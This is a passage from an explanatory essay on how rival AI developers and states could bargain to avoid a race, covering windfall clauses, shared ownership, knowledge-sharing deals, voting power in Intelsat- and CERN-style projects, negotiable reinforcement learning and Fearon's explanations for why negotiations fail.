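Unequal patience matters more. If offers follow each other quickly and Birch loses twice as much as Alder from each month of delay, Alder gets two-thirds of the extra 60, ending up with 70 to Birch's 30. A developer that is running out of money would therefore get a worse deal. So might one that fears an imminent disaster more than its rival does, even if that fear is why the talks began.

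Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that the fallback has this effect only if the race continues during the talks or the talks might collapse into it. Suppose both sides stop racing during the talks and earn nothing until they agree. Alder can still walk out and get 30 from the race, but that threat isn't credible if staying will bring it about 50, so two equally patient parties split the 100 evenly. A truce during the talks would therefore help the laggard, so the leader has a reason to refuse one.

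### Racing to get better terms

Under Nash's rule, without any limit on what Birch can receive, Alder gets

(100 + Alder's fallback − Birch's fallback)/2.

If Alder raises its fallback to 50 by racing before the talks, the split moves from 60–40 to 70–30 in its favor. The prospect of talks can therefore give a party a reason to race.

Alder might gain even from a race that did a lot of damage. If racing for position cut the total from 100 to 90, Alder would still get 65. Racing would leave it worse off only if the total fell below 80. Alder could also weaken Birch, for example by getting its government to cut off Birch's supply of chips. Alder would gain half a point for each point that Birch's fallback lost.

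Birch has the same incentives. If both raise their fallbacks by 10, the split stays at 60 and 40, and they have raced for longer. They could avoid this by tying the terms to their positions on a date before anyone expected talks. A leader whose fallback had since risen to 50 would still do better under the old terms than in the race, but it would probably ask for more.

### Sharing the winner's prize

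Whatever split they choose, the laggard has to receive its share in some form. Suppose pacing alone would give Alder 75 and Birch 25. To reach a split of 60 and 40, Alder must give Birch something worth 15.

Developers could agree in advance to share the gains after one of them has won. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits they later make. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of the world's annual output. It would owe 1 per cent of any profits between that level and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent of world output, and half of everything above.

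A company that made $5 trillion in profit in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion, just under a tenth of that profit. The expected cost when the company makes the promise is much lower, because such profits are unlikely. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning them, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that cost at about $650 million in present value, some 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They argue that American law would allow the promise, since courts judge a corporate gift by its expected cost at the time, not its eventual cost.

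The money would go to humanity at large, especially people harmed by AI, such as those who lost their jobs to it. Governments could tax the profits instead, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the clause needs the consent of only a few companies, doesn't rule out taxes, and can send money across borders.

The clause could also make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds it to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams give up safety for speed. The winner donates a fraction of the prize, but only if every competitor has signed the clause. Donating makes winning less valuable. If the winner gives everything away, winning is worth no more than losing, so every firm chooses total safety.

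Whether firms would sign depends on how much they like the causes that receive the money. Two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2 both expect to gain from pledging the whole prize if they consider the donation at most about 0.4 times as bad as a disaster. For five firms with an enmity of 1, the limit is 0.93 under the formula of Bova and colleagues, because the race is so dangerous that the firms would accept almost any safe alternative.

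A firm might back out of the clause once it knew it was winning. O'Keefe and colleagues hope careful contracts and monitoring will prevent most evasion, but accept that the clause alone probably can't stop a firm determined to break the law. Bova and colleagues argue that firms would rarely want to leave, because most would still prefer the clause to an unrestrained race even after learning their positions in it.

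Their own model gives reason to doubt this. A leader that is far enough ahead chooses total safety even without the clause, so the clause costs it money without making it any safer. In the two-firm example, a leader is this far ahead about 56 per cent of the time. The firms therefore have to be bound by the clause before they know who is ahead, and it must still bind the winner, which may by then be very powerful.

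Tan's race model suggests how large the loser's share would need to be. The first developer to deploy AGI pays a fixed cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the other developer gets a share *S*. If the system fails, each developer loses *D*. The first developer expects

(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

and the other expects

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The disaster term cancels out, so going first is better as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

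Suppose that *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and the system is 80 per cent likely to be safe. If the winner takes everything, developers deploy once *V* passes 12.5. Counting both developers' losses, deployment is worthwhile only if *V* is above 62.5. Giving the loser 40 per cent of the value raises the developers' threshold to 62.5. The larger *D* is, the closer the loser's share must be to half.

Tan proposes sharing the gains through a windfall clause that pays the losing rival. O'Keefe and colleagues' version would pay humanity at large, so a rival that cared nothing for the causes it funded would have as much reason to race as before. Tan also considers making the first developer post collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. But the full amount would be twice the cost of the disaster, more than any company or state could put up.

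Sharing the prize also does little to stop a developer from wanting to go first if it trusts its own system more than its rival's. If Alder thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and Birch's only 70 per cent, deploying first is worth an extra 10 to Alder, because it lowers the chance of losing 100 from 30 to 20 per cent. That alone covers the cost of deploying, so Alder would want to go first even if the two shared the prize equally.

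### Holding shares in each other

Rival companies could also share the prize by owning part of each other. The loser would then share in the winner's gains through dividends or a higher share price. If each owned a fraction *S* of the other, the difference between winning and losing would be multiplied by 1 − 2*S*, the same factor that appears in Tan's model.

In the original prisoner's dilemma between Alder and Birch, finishing first was worth 100 and finishing second 20. If each owned 30 per cent of the other, those prizes would become 76 and 44. The gain from racing alone would then be too small to outweigh the shared cost of 10, and the game would become a stag hunt.

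The main objection to developers holding large stakes in each other is that they would have less reason to compete for customers. They could limit the harm by issuing non-voting shares that pay out only when profits reach windfall levels, so that ordinary sales would not affect the payment. Shared ownership is unlikely to work between American and Chinese developers, because each government would have to let a foreign rival own part of a company it considers vital to national security.

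### Paying in computing power

A leader could instead give the laggard a share of its compute. The laggard could use it to sell AI services or do scientific research, and would benefit from AI without having to build the most advanced system itself.

But the laggard could also use the chips to train a competing system, so the leader might be equipping a rival in the race it wanted to stop. To prevent this, the leader could keep the chips in its own data centres and rent out time on them. Stafford and Trager mention a similar arrangement, in which the laggard uses the leader's technology through an online service without learning how it works. The leader could then cut off a laggard that broke the agreement, but it could also cut off one that complied, so a state would be unwise to rely on such access for anything essential.

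### Knowledge in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager's "IAEA solution" is meant to protect both sides by compensating the laggard with knowledge, shared a little at a time. It is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they aren't building weapons.

In their model, two states accumulate discoveries, and any new discovery might be the breakthrough that wins the race. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the agreement, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts its own research, both go back to racing.

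The leader is then certain to reach the breakthrough first and avoids the accidents the laggard's research would have caused. The laggard gets a steady supply of tested knowledge without paying for research.

Stafford and Trager find that sharing knowledge can sustain an agreement where paying cash would fail. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If it pays in instalments, its lead keeps growing until the laggard is too far behind to be a threat and the leader has no reason to continue paying. The laggard foresees this and would rather start racing before that point. The leader foresees that too, so it would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to race to remain credible.

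The gap between the leader and the laggard still has to be the right size. In one of their examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader that is three or more ahead would rather share nothing, so they can agree only when the gap is two. If losing the race becomes much less harmful, they cannot agree at any gap. The laggard would always accept a deal, but the leader no longer worries enough about losing to offer one. High stakes can therefore make this kind of agreement easier.

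The agreement can sometimes hold even if the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing research in secret. The laggard may not find cheating worthwhile if the breakthrough is probably a long way off, or if accidents are likely or would be severe.

Stafford and Trager cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a precedent. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons but offered other countries little in return. Many objected, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade. The final treaty promised them "the fullest possible exchange" of technology for peaceful uses. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons and nine have, although American security guarantees also helped keep that number low.

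Critics of the bargain point out that peaceful nuclear technology can help a country build a bomb. Some studies have found that countries receiving it are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager reply that one of those studies also found that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers helped only countries that had joined such agreements.

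The objection is harder to answer for AI. A nuclear power station is recognisably different from a bomb, but the methods that improve a commercial AI model may also bring a developer closer to AGI. In Stafford and Trager's model, everything the leader shares moves the laggard closer to the breakthrough. The laggard's ability to resume the race gives the leader a reason to keep to the agreement, but also makes the laggard dangerous if the agreement breaks down.

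### A promise to help the leader

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged to help a safety-conscious rival that nears AGI first, without asking for compensation. The pledge would typically take effect when the rival had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would in effect give the leader its staff and computing power, and the leader could take more care because it had one fewer rival. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the pledge and a cap on investors' returns as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

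A laggard that has already promised to help gives up most of its bargaining power. If Birch can't threaten to race, Alder has little reason to offer it 40. Under its charter, OpenAI would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements". But those talks would begin when the leader was about two years from AGI and in a very strong position.

The promise's present status is unclear. The campaign group Not For Private Gain's *November update* listed it among the commitments that survived OpenAI's restructuring. *Our principles*, a new set of principles that OpenAI's chief executive published in April 2026 (Altman, 2026), does not include it, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. Yet the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before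 going further. This commits OpenAI to much less, since he names no trigger and doesn't say who would stop.

### Paying a broker

Side payments usually go from one rival to another. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes that both rivals pay a broker instead. The broker would match developers that could gain by pooling computing power, data or research, and charge them a fee for each deal. They would pay because finding a suitable partner, protecting their secrets and writing the contract would cost them more without the broker. A developer that bypassed the broker would lose access to future deals.

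Pooling resources also speeds up both developers, which makes a disaster more likely. Kapelko therefore sets the fee equal to the extra expected harm and uses the money for safety research. In Tan's terms, the research raises *π*, the chance that a system is safe, until developers no longer have a reason to deploy at an expected loss.

The plan fails if more than a critical share of the safety research also makes AI more capable, because the money then speeds up the race more than it helps safety. Arranging more deals can't fix that. In a stricter version of the model, even a small spillover into capabilities makes a very large volume of deals counterproductive.

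Kapelko would therefore fund only projects whose results correlate weakly with general capability, and would publish the measurements. No screening method can remove the overlap entirely, but Kapelko argues that an imperfectly screened fund would do no worse than today's safety grants, which nobody screens in this way. That comparison leaves out that the broker, unlike today's grants, would get its money from helping two frontier developers move faster.

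## Making joint decisions about a shared project or system

Suppose Alder and Birch stop racing and build one system together. They can use a bargaining solution such as Nash's to divide the expected gains when they sign the agreement, but they will disagree again later about when to release the system or whom to admit to the project. They also have to decide whose aims the system serves when their instructions conflict. Social choice theory studies rules, such as voting, for turning several parties' preferences into one decision.

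### What voting can and cannot do

If a third partner, Cedar, joins, the three could vote on whether to release the system to everyone, license it to members only, or hold it back.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alder** | Release | License | Hold back |
| **Birch** | License | Hold back | Release |
| **Cedar** | Hold back | Release | License |

Two of the three prefer releasing to licensing, two prefer licensing to holding back, and two prefer holding back to releasing. Whatever they choose, a majority would rather have something else. If they vote on two options first and then vote between the winner and the third option, the third option always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the result.

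In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of members' rankings into one consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. If every member prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too. The group's order of any two options must depend only on how members rank those two. And no member can be a dictator, meaning someone whose preferences always prevail.

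Voters may also have a reason to lie. Suppose the partners first vote between releasing and licensing the system, then between the winner and holding it back. If all three vote honestly, they end up holding the system back, which is Alder's last choice. If Alder instead votes for licensing in the first round, even though it prefers releasing, licensing wins both rounds and Alder gets its second choice. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that if a rule picks a single winner from the members' rankings, and at least three options can win, then either one member dictates the outcome or a member can sometimes get a result it prefers by misstating its preferences.

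Neither theorem makes joint control impossible. Majority voting works well when there are only two options. It also works when the options lie along a line, such as the pace of development, and each partner prefers paces closer to its favourite. The middle partner's favourite then beats every other pace, and nobody gains by lying about their preferences. These guarantees fail when one vote settles pace, access and the system's values together, because those options don't lie on a single line.

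Both theorems also concern rules that use only rankings, which leave out how much each partner cares about an issue. Partners reveal this when they trade concessions, but they can exaggerate it, so bargaining doesn't remove the incentive to lie.

### Votes and power

Shares of the vote, which partners often argue over, can be a poor guide to influence. Suppose Alder has 50 votes, Birch 49 and Cedar 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. It passes only if Alder and at least one other partner support it, so Birch has no more influence over the result than Cedar.

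The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, counts how often each member is critical, meaning that a winning coalition would lose without it. Alder is critical in all three coalitions. Birch and Cedar are each critical only when they join Alder without the other. That makes five critical positions, so Alder has 3/5 of the power and Birch and Cedar have 1/5 each, even though Birch has 49 votes and Cedar has one.

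The index treats every coalition as equally likely, although in practice some alliances are more likely than others. It is still useful for checking a voting rule before anyone knows what the disputes will be about.

Something very similar happened at Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, the US began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the US's votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the US needed some European support to pass them. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days.

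The Europeans negotiated as one bloc, so this analysis counts them as one and groups Canada, Australia and Japan as another. For the first 60 days, the US and Europe each had half the power and the other bloc had none. After that, the US had 3/5 and the other two blocs had 1/5 each, even though Europe had almost four times as many votes as Canada, Australia and Japan combined. Europe could therefore delay a budget but not block it permanently.

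Forethought adds that Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. The voting rules may still have mattered, because members who know they would lose a vote have a reason to settle beforehand.

### An Intelsat for AGI

A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), applies the model to AI in unusual detail, though its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would stop training frontier models outside it.

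The US would own 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. The project would set aside 10 per cent for countries in good standing, meaning mainly those that don't train frontier models without its permission. It would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries and to companies. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have none.

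Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions include which principles the AI must follow and when to deploy it. The note's summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders for these, but the draft treaty in the appendix requires only the two-thirds vote.

That difference could decide who controls the project. At the start, nobody has bought any of the 23 per cent. The 10 per cent set aside probably wouldn't count in votes either, because only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment sit on the board. If the treaty means two-thirds of the votes that members can cast, the US has 52 of the 67 votes, or 78 per cent. It could then make major decisions alone until other countries had bought more than 11 per cent of the equity. If the treaty means two-thirds of all the equity, the founders together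 hold just enough, and any founder with more than a third of 1 per cent could block a decision.

The table gives the Banzhaf index under each reading while only the founders vote.

| Decision rule | US | Each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary decisions: simple majority** | 100% | 0% |
| **Major decisions: two-thirds of votes that members can cast** | 100% | 0% |
| **The same, plus six of the nine founders** | 25% | 9% |
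| **Major decisions: two-thirds of all equity** | 11% | 11% |

On the reading that most favours the US, requiring six founders' consent reduces the US share of power from 100% to 25%, though the US could still block any major decision. This requirement would benefit US allies far more than a slightly larger share of the equity would.

Physical control matters as well as votes. Half of the project's compute would be in the US, so Forethought proposes two measures to stop the US from seizing the system once it works. The data centres would have kill switches, and every founder's leaders would have access to them. If it proves technically possible, the project would also encrypt the finished model and give each founder a piece, so that nobody could run it unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

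The arrangement would be temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Intelsat also began with a temporary arrangement. The US accepted a later loss of influence in return for early control and a quick agreement, and from 1973 its vote was capped at 40 per cent. But American dominance in satellites was likely to fade, and Forethought concedes that the US may be less willing to make this trade if it expects its lead in AI to grow. That possibility should also worry the allies, since a promise to renegotiate is worth little if one partner becomes much stronger in the meantime.

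### A CERN for AI

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote. Each state sends a scientific delegate and a political one. According to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, this pairing balances scientific ambition against political reality.

The best-developed plan for an AI version is *Building CERN for AI*, which the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published in early 2025. European countries and trusted partners such as Canada would found the project, which would cost €30–35 billion over three years. CFG wants national political representatives on the board instead of scientists, arguing that politicians would otherwise exert influence unofficially. Managers would run the project from day to day, two expert boards would advise, and companies would have no vote.

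Strategic decisions could require a supermajority of all full members and a separate supermajority of the founders, who would negotiate the threshold. The second requirement would matter only once other countries joined, because at first the founders would be the only full members. With 30 founders, one vote each and a two-thirds threshold, any 11 founders could block a decision, however many countries joined later.

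A powerful state has little reason to join a project with equal votes if dozens of small states can outvote it. Weighted voting makes it easier to attract powerful states, according to *Lit review of some international organisations*, but it also raises the risk that they will exploit other members, and members comply less. The same review finds that organisations usually keep their strictest voting rules for money, security and changes to the founding treaty.

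Seven European countries launched a much smaller joint project in December 2026. EFAI is a non-profit research laboratory that will combine public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the initial funding as over €1 billion and the expected start of work as the second quarter of 2027. With this much private money involved, whether companies should vote becomes a practical question. CFG would let them advise, and Forethought would let them own non-voting shares.

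### Building one system for partners who disagree

Partners can't vote on every action of a system that acts thousands of times a second, so they have to agree beforehand on how it will weigh their aims. The economist John Harsanyi's classic answer is to give each party's aims a fixed weight and maximise the weighted sum. If the parties have the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy (one that can't be improved for one party without making another worse off) maximises a weighted sum of this kind.

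Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that fixed weights fail when the parties hold different beliefs. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. Each gets 20 if the robot splits the cake, but expects 27 if it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour. No fixed pair of weights can give both of them an expected 27, because the colour doesn't change what the cake is worth to either of them.

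The general rule is like settling a bet. Write *w* for Alder's starting weight and 1 − *w* for Birch's. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that Alder and Birch gave beforehand to whatever the system has since observed. A Pareto-optimal system chooses the action with the largest value of

*wp* × (Alder's expected value) + (1 − *w*)*q* × (Birch's expected value)

and works out each party's expected value from that party's own beliefs. As a share of the total, Alder's weight is now

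*wp*/(*wp* + (1 − *w*)*q*).

Suppose the partners start with equal weights. Alder thinks the next model is 80 per cent likely to fail a safety test, and Birch thinks 40 per cent. If it fails, Alder's weight becomes 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 2/3, and Birch's becomes 1/3. If it passes, Alder's weight falls to 1/4 and Birch's rises to 3/4.

The proof uses an imaginary coin toss. With probability *w*, the world works as Alder believes and only Alder's aims count, and with probability 1 − *w*, it works as Birch believes and only Birch's aims count. The best policy for this imaginary world is also Pareto-optimal for the real partners. As evidence comes in, the system uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, to revise its estimate of how the coin landed, and the partners' weights change with that estimate.

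Suppose the system divides computing time, and each partner's value rises with the logarithm of its share, so extra time is worth less the more a partner already has. The best division then gives each partner a share equal to its weight. Alder expects about 58 per cent of the time (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/4), and so does Birch (0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 3/4). Both would sign because both expect to do better than with a fixed half.

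Disagreement about danger made a deal harder in the earlier example, where Alder put the shared cost of racing at 40 and Birch put it at 10. In a joint project, it gives the partners something to trade. The more worried partner gets more influence if its warnings come true, in exchange for giving some up if they don't.

### After one side has lost the bet

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the idea in a simulation where a program moved around a small grid on behalf of two parties who wanted it to reach different goals. The first party believed that every move would succeed, and the second that each move had a 20 per cent chance of going wrong. When every move did succeed, the program initially headed for the second party's goal, then turned round after eight successes in a row and headed for the first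 party's.

Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing party would have expected at each step. The doubter remained hopeful until the program turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the party that had thought this impossible immediately lost all its weight and knew that the program would never reach its goal. An overconfident state could lose all say over a shared AI in the same way.

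Desai and colleagues note that a losing party may be tempted to stop cooperating. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, expect such contracts to help only if the parties still honour them once the bets are settled. Suppose building its own system would be worth as much to Birch as 40 per cent of the shared one. Birch would sign, expecting 58 per cent, but would leave if the model failed the test and Birch's share fell to a third. Alder can predict this, so Birch's promise to accept the result isn't credible.

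The partners might stick to a smaller bet. If the partner whose prediction was closer gets 60 per cent and the other gets 40, Alder expects 56 per cent and Birch 52. Both still expect more than a fixed half, and the loser has no reason to leave. The partners give up some of the possible gains for a deal they are more likely to keep.

Critch lists other gaps. The theorem doesn't fix the starting weights, so the partners still have to bargain over them. Even a policy that ignores one party completely can be Pareto-optimal. The partners may also exaggerate how good their alternatives to a deal are, or misreport their beliefs. The theorem also assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Birch suspects that Alder's 80 per cent estimate rests on private test results, Birch should change its own estimate before betting against Alder.

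The event is another weak point, since a partner that runs the safety test can influence who wins. The rule also gives more accurate forecasters more power over what the system does for everyone, though they don't necessarily have better aims. This may be efficient for those who signed, but it is hard to defend to anyone who didn't.

### Combining many people's values

Companies already combine many people's preferences when training AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, the developer trains a scoring program on their judgements, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. People disagree, so the developer's method of combining their judgements is in effect a voting rule, even if nobody chose it as one.

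Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose that rule deliberately and use social choice theory to help decide who gives feedback, what kind they give, and how to combine and use it. A later survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), covers work that uses conditions like Arrow's to prove where existing methods fail.

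When a developer combines people's rankings of possible answers, adding a losing answer can change which one wins. Suppose three people rank answer X above Y above Z, and two rank Y above Z above X. The developer gives each answer a point every time a person ranks it above another answer. X gets 6 points, Y gets 7 and Z gets 2, so Y wins. Without Z, X would beat Y by three points to two. In a joint project, the partner that chose which answers people compared could use this to steer the system's values.

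The moral parliament is another way to combine conflicting values. Nick Bostrom, who developed the idea with Toby Ord, described it in 2009 as a method for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The delegates then bargain and vote. For a shared AI system, the delegates could represent the partners' aims instead.

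Under ordinary majority voting, a partner with 52 per cent of the delegates could ignore the rest. Bostrom therefore suggested that delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, even though the option with the most votes wins. Small groups then have votes worth trading, so they can give way on most issues to get what they want on the few they care about most.

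Real governments would need an actual lottery. Unlike imaginary delegates, they would not falsely believe that chance decides the vote when the largest bloc always wins. Drawing one member's ballot at random also means that nobody gains by lying, because a ballot counts only if it is drawn. But a member with 1 per cent of the ballots would have a 1 per cent chance of getting its way on anything, including an unsafe release. The partners would have to rule out the most dangerous options first, and they would need another procedure for agreeing on what those are.

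### People with no seat

All of these methods start from a list of parties, and the list can matter more than the method. Under equal voting, the European Union has far more influence as 27 members than as one. A government on the list may represent millions of citizens who reject its aims. A policy can also be Pareto-optimal for the listed parties and terrible for everyone else, because Pareto optimality depends only on the preferences of those parties.

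The nine founding countries of Forethought's project have less than a tenth of the world's people. Forethought admits that this is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything. The plan leaves China out of the founding group because the US would probably not agree to include it. It leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join later. Both could apply for ordinary membership.

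Non-member countries in good standing would get a share of the profits, access to some of the AI models and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Half of the equity set aside for these countries would be split equally among them, and the other half would be split by population. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* also calls for major benefits for outsiders, because the first AGI project might grow into a world government.

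These benefits are generous compared with what most countries could expect from a race they can't win. But the members would decide which countries are in good standing, and could cut off the rest from all trade in AI. Outsiders would have no vote on that decision or on the principles the system follows. The countries best placed to object would be those able to build a rival system, so members would have more reason to listen to China than to Nigeria.

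## Why talks fail when a deal would benefit everyone

A war destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so states that can foresee its likely result should be able to agree on that result in advance and avoid the losses. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fight anyway. The same question applies when two developers race even though both would give something up to avoid it.

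In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that leaves them with more than that. In general, suppose state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost A a fraction *a* of the prize and B a fraction *b*. Both then prefer peace if A's share is between

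*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

The range is as wide as the two costs combined, so a more destructive contest leaves more room for a deal.

Fearon identified three reasons why rational states might fail to reach a deal that would benefit them all. They may have hidden information and a reason to misstate it, they may want something that is hard to divide, or they may doubt each other's promises, especially when power is shifting.

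### Hidden strength

If both states were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. But rational states with the same facts should make the same forecast, so on Fearon's account at least one of them must know something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each also wants good terms and may get worse ones by telling the truth.

Suppose an agreement between Alder and Birch is worth 100 and the race is worth 30 to Alder. The race's value to Birch depends on Birch's unreleased systems, and Alder knows only that this value is 10 with probability 0.6 and 40 with probability 0.4. Alder makes one final offer, and Birch accepts any offer worth at least as much to it as the race.

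| Alder's offer to Birch | If Birch is weak (60%) | If Birch is strong (40%) | Alder's average | Both developers' average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **40** | Deal, Alder keeps 60 | Deal, Alder keeps 60 | 60 | 100 |
| **10** | Deal, Alder keeps 90 | Race, Alder gets 30 | 66 | 88 |

The low offer fails four times in ten, but Alder still gains 6 on average by making it, while the two developers together lose 12. Alder will make the low offer whenever it thinks Birch is more than 50 per cent likely to be weak.

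Birch can't solve this by talking. A weak Birch would also claim a fallback of 40, because the claim would earn it an extra 30 if Alder believed it, so Alder should ignore the claim. Fearon proves more generally that announcements that carry no penalty for lying change neither the other side's demand nor the risk of war.

Expensive signals are more convincing because a weaker or less determined state would not want to send them. This is partly why states mobilise troops, build weapons or sign alliances. But Fearon warns that such signals can make war more likely, because they demonstrate a willingness to risk it. The obvious signal for a developer is to buy a great deal of compute, but that is also a way of racing.

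Fearon's historical cases show both problems. In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders expected Russia to bluff, so they discounted the warning. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they could easily defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put its odds of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it merely said so, and a state that reveals its war plans is likely to fight less well.

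### Why no procedure is perfect

In the example, a mediator who imposed a 60–40 split would prevent every failure. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that in some bargaining situations no procedure can prevent every failure.

Suppose Alder wants to pay Birch to pause. Only Alder knows the most it would pay, and only Birch knows the least it would accept. Under the conditions of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, no bargaining procedure produces a deal every time Alder's maximum exceeds Birch's minimum. The theorem assumes that the two figures are independent, that each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and that the ranges overlap, so a worthwhile deal is possible but not certain. It also assumes that either side can walk away after learning its own figure, that no outsider adds money, and that each side will misstate its figure when doing so benefits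 it.

Getting both sides to be honest is difficult because it costs money. One procedure gives neither side a reason to lie: Alder pays what Birch says the pause costs, and Birch receives what Alder says the pause is worth. If the pause is worth 70 to Alder and costs Birch 40, Alder pays 40, Birch receives 70, and someone has to supply the other 30.

If the pause's value and its cost are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, even the best bargaining procedure produces a deal only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. The parties miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals, but lose only about 16 per cent of the possible gains because the missed deals are the least valuable.

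Each condition also suggests a remedy. A third government could add money, or the parties could commit to a deal before they learn their own figures. A fixed split can work if everyone knows that a deal beats the race, as in the earlier example. The parties could also find a way to prove what they know.

### Secret systems and private fears

Rivals often can't tell how capable each other's unreleased systems are. A weak developer wants to look strong, and a strong one may hide a breakthrough because showing it would help others copy it or frighten a government into acting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to this contest and concludes that hidden information and unreliable promises both add to the risk of pre-emptive war.

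Private knowledge about risk creates a similar problem. With fallbacks of 30 and 10, Nash's rule gives Alder 60. Suppose Alder discovers a flaw that will delay only its own system and lower its fallback to 10. Disclosing the flaw would cut Alder's share to 50, so it has a reason to keep quiet.

Evidence of a danger that would hurt both developers equally should be easier to share. If the danger lowers both fallbacks by 20, Alder still gets 60, and Birch has more reason to make a deal. But Birch may suspect Alder of exaggerating to slow Birch down, so Alder would need to share the evidence as well as its conclusions.

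Even opening the laboratories might not be enough to end the disagreement about AI risk. Fearon notes that people with the same facts can still disagree when a problem is too complex for them to reason through perfectly, and much of the disagreement about AI risk seems to be of this kind.

### Prizes that are hard to divide

Fearon doubts that many prizes are truly indivisible, because parties can usually add money or another issue to the deal, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Rivals could also draw lots for control of the first superintelligence, even if only one side can have it. If control were worth 100, a draw that gave Alder a 60 per cent chance and Birch a 40 per cent chance would be worth more to each than the race.

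Fearon argues that domestic politics usually rules out solutions such as taking turns or holding a lottery. A dispute over the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War. The two candidates could in principle have taken turns as king, but this would have violated too many conventions. A government would find it about as hard to tell its citizens that it had lost superintelligence in a lottery. Even if a lottery settled who got superintelligence, the loser would have a strong reason to start racing again, so the parties would still need a way to enforce the result.

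### Revealing secrets on condition

If Birch is strong, it could prove it by letting Alder inspect its systems. Being able to prove strength is often enough to reveal who is strong, because the strongest party proves its strength, the next strongest then has to do the same, and soon any party that stays silent looks weak. This fails when the proof also gives away other information.

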